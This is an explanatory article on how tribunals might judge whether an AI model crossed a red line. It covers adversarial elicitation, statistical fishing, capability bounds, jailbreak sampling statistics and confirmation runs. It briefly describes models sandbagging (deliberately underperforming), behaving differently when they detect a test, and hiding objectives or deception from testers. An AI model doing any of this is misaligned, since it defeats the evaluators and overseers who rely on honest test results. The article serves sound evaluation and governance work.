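# Worst-case testing and statistical fishing in disputes over whether an AI system crossed a red line

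## What are the two sides arguing about?

In AI policy, a red line is a ban, intended to have no exceptions, on an AI capability, behaviour or use. Scientists and campaigners have proposed red lines against autonomous cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, and systems that copy themselves without permission. A red line has little force until a court, regulator or treaty body can make a breach finding, a formal decision that the line was crossed. Much of the evidence for a breach finding would come from tests, and testers may have to try very many times before an AI system produces the forbidden result. Safety evaluators consider such a search necessary, but a company accused on the basis of its results may call it fishing.

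In an invented case, inspectors want to know whether a company's AI model has crossed a red line concerning a certain kind of cyberattack. They build a simulated computer network, to avoid harming a real one, and make 10,000 attempts to get the model to complete the prohibited attack inside it. A program called an automatic grader reads the record of each attempt and marks three as successes and the rest as failures. The inspectors report that the model crossed the red line, and the company denies it.

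### Two readings of the same test

For the inspectors, the result means that the model can do it. Somebody who wanted to break into a real network would also keep trying, and would need only one attempt to work. Their method is adversarial elicitation: a deliberate search for the prompts, tools, settings or training that draw the most dangerous performance from a system. On this reading the 10,000 attempts are a sign of diligence, and a shorter search might have missed something that was there all along. A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, contains an argument of this type about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety filters. People find jailbreaks through intensive, directed search, so the post treats them as something other than random errors and concludes that statistical error bounds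 are an insufficient test. Developers would have to secure good behaviour "for essentially all human inputs". (The post carries its authors' opinions, and the OECD has not adopted them.)

The developer complains that picking three results from 10,000 is statistical fishing, which means making many attempts or analyses and reporting the favourable ones as if they were the only ones. The complaint rests on what statisticians call the multiple-comparisons problem. Almost any test gives a false alarm now and then. If false alarms are rare and somebody runs the test once, an alarm deserves attention. Over thousands of runs, however, a few false alarms become likely even where there is nothing to find. A reader who sees only the alarms cannot tell whether they are real. To judge them, the reader needs to know how many times the test ran and how often it gives a false alarm.

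Mistakes could enter the invented case in several ways, some more helpful to the developer than others. If the grader misread a transcript in which the model only claimed to have finished the attack, no attack took place in that run. If the model guessed a password by luck, the attack did take place, and the two sides would argue about whether a lucky run reveals an ability. Inspectors can also turn near misses into successes, without any error by the grader, if they decide what counts as "completing" the attack only after reading the transcripts. The inspectors can answer part of this by pointing out that the multiple-comparisons problem concerns false alarms, and that three transcripts are few enough for an expert to read. If the expert confirms that the model completed the attack, the 9,997 failures don't change that, though they may still affect what else follows from it.

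Checking either reading requires the attempt log, the full record of the test campaign, including its failures, settings, exclusions and stopping rule. Adversarial elicitation and statistical fishing can involve exactly the same tests, but they differ in how the results are reported. Inspectors who report "three successes in 10,000 attempts" and hand over the log are not fishing in the sense defined above, because they have not presented the successes as the whole of the evidence. They may still claim too much from the successes, for instance by suggesting that the model behaves this way for ordinary customers.

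### Three kinds of claim

A capability claim is a claim that a system can do something under at least some conditions. This is the point at issue when a rule's wording is "must not be able to". A confirmed success is direct evidence for such a claim, however long it took to find, and failures matter mainly as a clue to whether the success was a fluke. The parties can still disagree about what "able" means. In ordinary speech, a golfer who once holed a tee shot is not able to hole tee shots, but the owner of a safe would say that a burglar who has opened it once is able to open it. A drafter who wants one of these senses has to specify it in the rule.

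If the rule is that a system "must not" do something, the accuser has to prove a conduct claim, namely that the system does the thing, or does it at a stated rate, under stated conditions of use. The dispute is then mostly about those conditions. The developer will point out that its customers do not normally build simulated networks and try thousands of variations on an attack. The inspectors will answer that some users are hostile, that the rule made no exception for them, and that "must not" means never. If the rule does not state the conditions of use, a tribunal can choose between these arguments only by supplying the conditions itself.

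A rule may also require that a system "must be protected against" misuse. This raises a safeguard claim, which says that a developer's protections fail against a stated kind of user or attacker. A model can be capable of the attack while its refusals, filters and account checks stop nearly everyone who asks for it. The strength of the evidence for a safeguard claim therefore depends heavily on whom the inspectors were imitating. If they switched the filters off for the test, their three successes can't be used to judge how well the filters work. If they used the public product with only a beginner's knowledge, the successes are evidence that a beginner could get through, at least one patient enough to make thousands of attempts.

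The two sides therefore disagree partly about which claim the 10,000 attempts are supposed to test. An inspector concerned with what the system can do and a developer concerned with how it actually behaves can both describe the test accurately and still reach opposite conclusions about whether the system crossed the red line.

### What the published proposals leave open

Few of the published proposals are drafted precisely enough to settle the matter in advance, as their wordings on cyberattacks show.

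One of the best-known lists of red lines is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of leading AI scientists. Its cyber line rules out any system "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause heavy financial losses or comparable harm. The phrase "able to" suggests that the line concerns capability, which favors the inspectors. But a simulated attack causes no financial losses, so a tribunal would have to decide whether success in the simulation stands for a real attack on that scale. It would also have to decide how much help the inspectors could give the model before the attack stopped being autonomous.

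Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and eight other members of a World Economic Forum council contributed to a different list, the Forum's *AI red lines*. Its cyber line reads as a rule about conduct: "Unauthorized system access by AI systems must not occur". On a literal reading, the model did not break this rule, because the inspectors in the invented case own the simulated network and invited the model to attack it. The three successes are at most evidence of what the model would do to somebody else's network.

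The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that two non-profit groups launched in September 2025, lists, as one example, a ban on the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". This wording combines a capability ("capable of"), an act by the developer (the release) and, in "uncontrolled", something close to a safeguard. The inspectors' successes are evidence only about the capability. The campaign's further details also set different conditions. One covers large-scale social engineering, meaning attacks that trick people into giving up their credentials, where such attacks are "accessible to novice actors". That phrase specifies a kind of user, as a safeguard claim must. Another covers the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws where this "systematically" outpaces the defenders' repairs, and three successes in 10,000 would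 hardly count as systematic.

The wording also varies within single documents. Under the IDAIS statement, systems should not be *able* to replicate themselves, and they should not *take actions* to increase their power unduly. For weapons of mass destruction, the test is whether systems *substantially increase* what human actors can do. The line on deception forbids a system that is able to mislead its designers or regulators "consistently", which combines a capability with a rate. The developer's 9,997 failures would be directly relevant under the deception wording but might not be under the replication wording.

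The post on the OECD's site combines all three kinds of claim in a single example about surveillance. The system must by design be *unable* to conduct public surveillance, it must *never* track the neighbours' movements, and it must be *robust* against jailbreaking. An accuser could fail to prove a breach of one requirement but prove a breach of another. The same post also requires a system to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons. Read strictly, "all" makes a single lapse a breach, however many attempts were made.

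The documents also define "behaviour" differently. Both the World Economic Forum list and the Global Call separate red lines on uses, which bind people, from red lines on behaviours, which concern the systems themselves. The World Economic Forum list defines unacceptable behaviours as conduct, meaning actions that systems must not take, while the Global Call describes behaviours as capabilities, or "what the AI systems can do".

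It would be unfair to read these documents as statutes. The Global Call does not endorse any specific line and leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. The World Economic Forum contributors say that listing a line does not mean they want it in regulations, and they concede that advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which grew out of expert discussions, sorts the proposals into seven domains, from manipulation to lethal autonomous weapons, and warns that its specific red lines do not represent full consensus among the participants. People in this field seem to agree more readily on which subjects need a red line than on which actions each line should prohibit.

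*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* includes a method for tightening the language. Policymakers would identify behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely unacceptable, then use analysis and case studies to narrow the grey area between them until little ambiguity remains. The post treats self-replication as fairly easy to define this way, since it involves identifiable actions, and power-seeking as hard. A low success rate after a long search is a different kind of grey area, but drafters could narrow it in the same way by stating how many successes count, under what conditions, and after how much searching. Several of the proposals would also have developers prove compliance beforehand, which would change who loses when the tests are inconclusive.

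### Who could make the finding

As of late November 2026, no international body appears to have the power to rule that an AI system crossed a red line, and public reporting shows no such ruling. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* states that there is no single global authority for AI. Its organisers want a treaty, national regulators and a technical verification body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and they asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, also called for international red lines in September (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026).

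Diplomacy since then has produced promises about testing. On 9 November the French presidency published Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration by governments and AI companies. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the signatories undertook to set up a common framework for evaluating advanced systems, to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats in a public repository, and to study whether to create a mechanism for international cooperation. A common framework could one day contain rules on attempt logs and long searches, but it would not by itself give anyone authority to declare a breach. The declaration has no timetable and no sanctions regime, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted. The French Center for AI Safety, which helps to run the Global Call, complained that the declaration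 lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for AI risk, with common approaches to testing and independent oversight (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He wanted it within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The following day he told the Security Council that states needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). These are still proposals, and the older talks on autonomous weapons are a reason for caution about the timetable. The states in those talks gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord and made no commitment to binding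 rules (WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report). The talks run by consensus, so any one country can block a result.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty on AI. According to the Council of Europe's *The Conference of the Parties*, the convention's treaty body has the task of advancing its implementation and modernisation. That falls short of a court's power to rule on a particular model. The European Union comes closer, because its AI Act bans some uses outright, including public social scoring, and regulators and courts inside the Union can enforce those bans. Even IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which outlines a future international body, would have developers make their case to domestic authorities.

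For now, only a national or regional authority could find a breach. The closest decided cases are court disputes over outputs that one party prompted a model to produce. None concerned an AI red line, so they are useful only as analogies.

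## Why do safety evaluators look for the worst case?

Safety evaluators mostly help developers and governments decide whether to release a model and with what protections. They developed their methods for these decisions, not for courtrooms, and they worry most about missing a dangerous ability. If an evaluator stops after 100 failed attempts but an attacker would succeed on the 4,000th, the evaluator has cleared a model that somebody can use to do harm.

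### Lower and upper bounds

A confirmed success shows that the model can complete the prohibited attack, at least in that simulation. If all 10,000 attempts fail, the inspectors have learned only that they did not find a way to make it succeed, because another team might have written better prompts or given the model better tools.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model's success on a test establishes a lower bound on its capability, meaning a level it has reached. They argue that no amount of testing of the present kind establishes an upper bound, meaning a level the model cannot exceed, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers elicited its best performance.

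Barnett and Thiergart's main example, now old, comes from CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory error in software) that it faced. The Naptime project then gave the same model a new scaffold, which is software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. The model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Anyone who had taken the 5% as an upper bound would have badly underestimated the model, even though the model itself had not changed. Barnett and Thiergart thought that future models might rely less on scaffolds, which would make the models' abilities easier to find, but they called this prediction very uncertain.

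A developer that wants to release a model without extra protections needs an upper bound on the model's potential harm, since it has to believe that users can't get anything worse out of the model than the testers did. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the worst harm a model could do, so most evaluations lean towards underestimating that harm. The document cites a competition that found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems in public use. It concludes that current tests are generally not good enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

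OpenAI reasoned this way in August 2026 about Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that internal tests and expert assessments had led the company to conclude that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework, and the announcement did not claim that Astra had reached it. A company can reasonably take precautions against a danger it has failed to exclude, but a tribunal deciding whether a system crossed a red line would normally want evidence that it did.

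The grader can also limit how much a failed search shows. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) treats both the examiner and the AI system as observers that can tell only some inputs apart. A system that draws finer distinctions than its examiner can answer as though it did not, without the examiner noticing. A system that draws coarser ones must give the same answer to two inputs that the examiner sees as different, so an examiner who tries both will catch it. Passing therefore establishes a minimum for the system's ability but no maximum, unless one assumes that the system is cooperating. Mahran proves this for the ability to draw distinctions, which is necessary for any task but not sufficient. In the invented case, an automatic grader unable to recognise an unfamiliar kind of break-in would mark it as a failure, and another 10,000 attempts would not correct the mistake.

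### When a failed search sets an upper bound

Evaluators still need a way to argue from failed tests to safety. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examines when they can do this. It defines a capability evaluation as an attempt to set a numerical upper limit on how badly particular models will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment.

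Such an evaluation has four steps. First, the developer chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model inserts into company code each month. Second, it builds a proxy task, a safer stand-in for the real thing, such as a set of programming problems in which the model tries to slip a backdoor past a monitor. Third, it elicits the model's best performance on that task. Fourth, it extrapolates from the result to the real measure of risk. In the invented case, the simulated network is the proxy, and the inspectors extrapolate when they draw conclusions about real networks.

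Elicitation uses stand-ins because the developer cannot invite real criminals to its test. Redwood Research calls such a stand-in a bounding adversary, meaning one that is at least as dangerous as whoever it represents. If the stand-in fails, the people it represents would presumably have failed too. For human attackers, the argument depends on comparing labour and skills. Redwood's post imagines a red team (testers who play the attacker) of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all the lone wolves who might try, and each is probably more skilled.

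The developer may also worry that something in real use could, without any human attacker, trigger dangerous behaviour that no test had brought out. The developer can test for this with a stand-in model that it has prompted or trained to behave as badly as the real one plausibly could.

10,000 failures amount to an upper bound only if several conditions hold. The testers must be at least as capable as the attackers they represent and have at least as much access to the model. The proxy task must resemble the real one closely enough that failure on the proxy predicts failure on the real task. The model must have been trying, or the testers must have found a way to make it try. The deployment must also be what Redwood Research calls stationary, meaning that the model and its surroundings stay as they were during the test.

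Deployments rarely stay the same for long. Six months after release, somebody may publish a scaffold as effective as Naptime's, and the earlier failures will be weak evidence of what the model can do with it. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests as tools improve and respond if the results get worse. This treats a changing deployment as a series of stationary ones, each with its own upper bound. The approach fails once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model or control who works on it. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could produce a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community".

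Barnett and Thiergart allow a similar exception to their rule about upper bounds. They accept that evaluators could in principle assess the risk of human misuse if the evaluators were better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Evaluators can gain an advantage by testing a version of the model without safety training, or by fine-tuning it (training it further on examples of the dangerous task). They lose this advantage if somebody steals the weights. It may also be too small against a state, which has large resources and partly secret abilities. Barnett and Thiergart judged that the evaluations of 2024 did not meet these conditions.

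Testers may be wrong to assume that the model is trying. It may be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. It may have picked up a general reluctance to do harm, even in a version its developer trained only to be helpful. Or it may imitate how a human would approach the task when a less human approach would work better. Redwood Research points to RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human experts did. Testers who fine-tune a model on human demonstrations could therefore teach it a worse method than its own. Training on the dangerous task should remove much of the underperformance if humans can demonstrate good work or at least recognise it, but it is less reliable when the best strategy is one that no human would think of.

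The upper bound from a failed search always depends on who searched and how. A careful evaluator would claim only that attackers no more skilled than the test team, with the same access and the tools available at the time, would probably have failed. That may be enough to rebut an accusation about amateurs using the public product, but it would be much weaker evidence where the red line forbids the capability itself.

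### What institutions expect of testers

The value of a failed search depends on the effort put into it, so somebody has to decide how much effort is enough. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to standardise the work. The Institute's paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage planning, access to tools such as a command line, scaffolds, groups of model copies that criticise one another, and "generating multiple candidate responses and then choosing the best one". The accused company in the invented case would call the last technique fishing, but the Institute includes it because users can do it too. The paper cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

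The protocol is a checklist. Before the main experiment, researchers set a baseline for judging whether a technique helped, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They guard against data leakage, where a model has already seen the answers, and against differences between the tasks used to tune a method and those used to test it. They also look for major failures, such as a low score caused by a model using a tool incorrectly, and try prompting techniques that might still raise the score. The Institute describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and treats some of its guidance on the craft as provisional.

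Two features of the protocol are relevant to the fishing complaint. Researchers choose the type of analysis as part of the design, which makes it harder to pick a flattering one afterwards, and they report negative results as well as positive ones. The Institute says it reports negative results so that colleagues don't duplicate work. The protocol does not entitle an accused developer to see a log of attempts, but a team that followed it would have much of the material for one.

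*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, lists twelve developers that have published their own safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These policies generally tie protective measures to capability thresholds, so the strength of the testing affects when the measures apply.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says tests should come close to eliciting everything that "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could get out of the system. OpenAI therefore uses the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and may also fine-tune the model if it plans to release the weights. It still regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and techniques keep improving. Redwood Research gives a similar account,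 including a warning about change over time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company began rewriting the framework in August.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, calls for "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in tests, so that they assess the systems people are likely to build with a model as well as the model alone. (Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while working on a task.) Google also acknowledges that "other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than it puts into assessing risk, and concludes that evaluations should be conservative. It makes an exception for the automation of AI research. Google does not expect anyone else to try much harder at this than it does, so it may rely partly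 on its own experience of whether its models speed up research.

Anthropic's earlier policies handled the uncertainty with a safety buffer, a gap between the warning signs that tests can detect and the dangerous capability itself. Barnett and Thiergart noted that the first version relied on this buffer explicitly, as did Google DeepMind's framework at the time. A later version relied on it implicitly. Barnett and Thiergart found the assumption of a gap poorly supported, since a dangerous capability might arrive at the same time as its warning sign. Anthropic has since replaced both versions.

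European rules are pushing developers to write such commitments down. In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and with California's law on advanced models. A November 2025 safety framework hosted by METR (2025) requires "state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to avoid underestimating model capabilities" and uses the EU term "systemic risk".

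The term "state-of-the-art" doesn't establish whether the testers tried as hard as an attacker would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on this point. It gave one framework 50% because the text listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use but didn't justify these as sufficient or link them to what potential attackers might do. A tribunal weighing a developer's clean test results would need an argument that the techniques were enough, as well as a list of them.

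### How much a clean result is worth

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur (2026) of APIsec Research Labs tries to quantify the asymmetry, and the result is less one-sided than the talk of lower bounds suggests. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model gives harmful answers at a worrying rate, p, with the hypothesis that it does so at an acceptable rate, p/2, to work out how far a test result should shift the odds between them. If n independent prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds of the worrying hypothesis are multiplied by [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

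AdvBench, a well-known test set, has 520 prompts. If the worrying rate is 1 in 1,000, a test of that size with no failures multiplies the odds of a problem by only 0.77, which is barely any evidence. If the worrying rate is 1 in 100, the same result cuts the odds about fourteenfold. Kaur rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, because they are informative about common harms. But they provide almost no evidence about rare harms, which may include the worst dangers.

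When the claim is about a rate, a few harmful results can count in the developer's favour, because there would have been more of them if the claim were true. If the inspectors alleged that the model completes the attack once in every thousand attempts, they should have seen about ten successes in 10,000 independent attempts, but they saw three.

For a capability claim, Kaur changes the question to whether the model can produce the forbidden output under any method of elicitation. A reproduced success multiplies the odds that it can by 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure would falsely report a success. If ε is 1%, the odds rise a hundredfold. A null result hardly changes the odds, because the search will usually miss a rarely shown ability even if the model has it. The 1/ε figure seems to be a best case, since it assumes that the same search would almost certainly succeed on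 a capable model. But expert checking of transcripts can make ε very small, so a success still shifts the odds much more than a null result does, even if by less than 1/ε.

Kaur's account of skilled searches is probably the most useful part of the paper for judging a red-team report. A search is informative to the extent that it separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. Suppose that a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds of danger ninefold, while a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to do the same for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign would succeed against 90% of both, its failure provides no information. (Kaur chose these rates for illustration and did not measure them.) Readers can therefore learn little from a high attack success rate unless they also know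 how often the method "succeeds" against acceptable models.

To measure the 90%, testers need a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. If their method can't elicit the capability from the reference model, its failure on the accused model is little evidence that the capability is absent. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. Even with a control, the accused model may behave differently from the reference model when it detects a test. Estimating how often the method flags an acceptable model is harder still.

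Kaur also warns against counting the attempts in an adaptive search as separate trials. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the last answer, has run one campaign and therefore one trial. If the inspectors in the invented case worked like this, their 10,000 attempts might amount to a few trials, or to one. A second trial would need a different operator or random seed and could carry nothing over from the first.

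Pratinav Seth and Vinay Kumar Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs are more pessimistic about clean results, for reasons that have little to do with sample size. Their paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026), sorts claims by whether tests of a system's outputs can support them. They rate such tests as sufficient to show that a capability is present and to set limits on bias, but insufficient to show that a system has no hidden objectives or does not deceive, because a model that conceals the property leaves the same record as one that lacks it. They reach a similar verdict on claims that a model's catastrophic capabilities stay within a limit, though they accept that tests are often adequate for narrow capability limits with moderate consequences.

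They then compare 21 governance instruments with the access that independent testers get. In each of their seven main cases, testers lack some of the access that the instrument relies on. They judge that testers could partly check compliance with the EU AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models if developers gave them structured access. But they believe that checking the claims of California's law would require access that no independent tester now has at scale. They acknowledge that these ratings involve judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal text.

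Seth and Sankarapu distinguish AI systems from aircraft and medical devices, for which regulators already accept test evidence. They argue that engineers understand how those products fail and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions they meet. For AI, they propose supplementing test outputs with evidence from inside the model, such as readings from probes of its internal activity, but they concede that these methods are immature.

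Their proposed pilot scheme would also have the parties fix a computing budget before the evaluation, such as one day on a single high-end chip, partly to prevent "adversarial fishing" by the verifier. That makes sense in the pilot, where the verifier's job is to reproduce evidence that the developer has submitted. It would be a poor general rule for adversarial elicitation, because an attacker does not stop after a day and a confirmed success on the second day would be just as real.

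### Testers who are better than any real attacker

The accused company may accept all of this and still object that the inspectors were more capable than any real attacker. They may have been professional hackers using a model without refusals, the best scaffold available and a government's computing budget. Their three successes would then show what such a team can do, but the company's actual customers and enemies might never be able to do the same. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, supports part of the objection. It distinguishes dangerous capability, which is potential, from realised harm, which also depends on the deployment, the user's intent and any filters on the output.

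Evaluators have good reason to look for the worst case when the purpose is to prevent harm. They can't know who will attack or what tools will exist next year, and experience suggests that tests miss abilities a system has more often than they find ones it lacks. An overestimate leads to unnecessary precautions or a delayed release, whereas an underestimate may go unnoticed until an attack. Evaluators can also argue that a capability claim is about the system, so it can be true even if it took a skilled person to demonstrate the capability. But testers who supply the crucial steps themselves are demonstrating their own ability rather than the system's.

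The objection is much stronger against a claim about particular users. Evaluators use a bounding adversary because an expert team's failure is good evidence that amateurs would fail, but the team's success is poor evidence that amateurs would succeed. OpenAI's threshold for high biological and chemical risk, for example, concerns meaningful help to "novice" actors with a basic technical background. If the model succeeded only when a team of virologists steered it, that would not by itself show that the model had reached the threshold.

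The gap in skill matters more for some tasks than for others. An amateur who makes 10,000 attempts to break into a network will usually notice the one that works, but it takes an expert grader to pick the three correct recipes for a nerve agent out of 10,000. The AI Security Institute's protocol accounts for this by modelling attackers with different technical skills, computing resources and ability to judge a model's outputs. Inspectors who first found the attack with an expert team could answer the objection by giving the public product to testers with the skills and budget of the attacker named in the rule, and seeing whether they succeed.

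## What does one success after many attempts prove?

The inspectors have to show that their three successes were real and not just luck before anyone argues about whether amateurs could repeat them. How hard this is depends on how many attempts the inspectors made and how often their grader makes mistakes.

### The chance of at least one hit

Suppose that every attempt has the same small chance p of success, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of another. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

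1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts | At least one success in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

If the inspectors' three successes are real, the best estimate of the success rate is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 attempts would produce no successes 97% of the time, while 10,000 would produce at least one 95% of the time. This is why evaluators run long searches. But the same arithmetic applies to accidental successes. A program that types random four-digit codes into a lock has a 1 in 10,000 chance each time, so it will probably open the lock within 10,000 tries, even with no skill at picking locks.

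Real attempts are seldom independent and equally likely to succeed. Repeating a prompt ten thousand times will never produce a success if the model always refuses it, while testers who learn from each answer may succeed much sooner than the formula predicts. The formula is most useful as a caution about how to interpret a "success rate".

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine an earlier study of jailbreaks, which reported that one method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and a rival on only 31%. The researchers had generated 392 answers to each request with the first method and judged the most promising one, but had judged a single answer from the rival. If each answer to a request has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%, so most of the gap could have come from the difference in the number of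 answers. Chouldechova and colleagues then put plain requests, with no jailbreak, to the older open model Llama 2. When they allowed 50 answers to each, at a setting that makes answers very random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in another study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test at an ordinary randomness setting. Llama 2 refused all 50 of their plain requests when asked once. When they asked for 100 answers to each, one automatic grader found at least one success for every request, and a stricter grader found one for half of them. An attacker can also ask repeatedly, so the result from repeated asking is a real safety concern. But "the model complied with 50% of requests" and "the model complied with none" can both describe the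 same model, so a tribunal needs to know how many times each request was made to interpret either figure.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Suppose that the accused model cannot carry out the attack at all, but the inspectors' grader wrongly passes 0.1% of failures. Among 10,000 failures, the expected number of false successes is 10,000 × 0.001, or ten. The chance of at least one is 99.995%. The inspectors have three, which is fewer than a harmless model would typically produce, so until somebody checks them they prove nothing. The bare count would begin to look unusual only at about 16, which random grading errors would reach roughly 5% of the time. (Three is in fact surprisingly low for an error rate of 0.1%, which suggests that the grader is better than that. It doesn't make the three any more likely to be genuine attacks.)

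Under Kaur's rule for capability claims, a reproduced success can multiply the odds by up to 1/ε, where ε is the chance of a false success. The rule gives the same answer if ε covers the whole procedure. For a single graded attempt, ε is 0.1%, so the factor is up to 1,000. But the inspectors made 10,000 attempts and reported whatever passed. That procedure yields at least one false success 99.995% of the time, so the factor is practically 1. An accuser who searches thousands of transcripts and then quotes the grader's error rate for one transcript has used the wrong ε.

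Statisticians call the chance of at least one false alarm in a group of tests the family-wise error rate. If inspectors run 20 independent tests on a harmless model, each for a different prohibited capability and each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the family-wise rate is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests is then allowed only a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, which keeps the family-wise rate at or below 5%. This holds even if the tests are not independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances.

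The correction also applies to developers. A developer that declares a model safe on 20 capabilities has 20 chances to be wrong. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) adapts Bonferroni's correction and a related one, Simes's, to such claims, and finds that several widely cited evaluations included too few attempts to support the accompanying safety claims.

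A stricter standard gives fewer false alarms but misses more of the real cases. For three promising transcripts, the inspectors can limit this drawback by trying them again instead.

### Confirmation runs

A confirmation run uses fresh trials to test a result found by search, with the pass mark fixed beforehand. The inspectors could take the three prompts that seemed to work, reset the simulated network, and run each prompt 20 more times. They would announce in advance that a prompt passes only if the grader marks at least three of its 20 runs as successes.

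If the model is incapable and the grader's errors are random, a false pass requires at least three errors in 20 runs. There are 1,140 ways to choose three runs from 20. The chance that the grader errs on a particular three runs and no others is 0.001³ × 0.999¹⁷. Multiplying these, and adding the tiny chance of four or more errors, gives about 1.1 in a million. The chance that at least one of the three prompts passes falsely is about 3.4 in a million.

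The inspectors need to correct for only the three prompts they reran, not all 10,000, because the original search determined which prompts were rerun but had no influence on the results of the fresh runs. Even if they gave all 10,000 prompts the same 20-run test, the chance of any false pass would be only about 1%. With a lower pass mark of one success in 20, each prompt would have a 2% chance of passing falsely, and the chance that at least one of the three would do so would be nearly 6%.

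Confirmation runs also help distinguish luck from skill. If the model got in by guessing a password, and the inspectors change the password before each new run, guessing will almost certainly fail. A method that keeps working against new passwords is good evidence of skill.

A failed confirmation is harder to interpret. A prompt that works 10% of the time would reach three successes in 20 runs only about a third of the time. With 100 runs and a pass mark of four, the same prompt would pass 99% of the time, and the chance of a false pass would still be below four in a million. Inspectors who expect a low success rate should therefore plan a longer run. If the three prompts are no different from any others, and every prompt works about 3 times in 10,000, even 100 runs will probably produce no successes. The inspectors would then have to rely on proof that the original attacks took place. They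 can also sometimes stop before completing the planned runs. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive a test with a preset stopping rule that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

### Errors that repeat

The figure of 1.1 in a million depends on the grader's errors being random. If something about a prompt misleads the grader, the grader may make the same mistake in all 20 fresh runs, which would give the prompt a perfect score.

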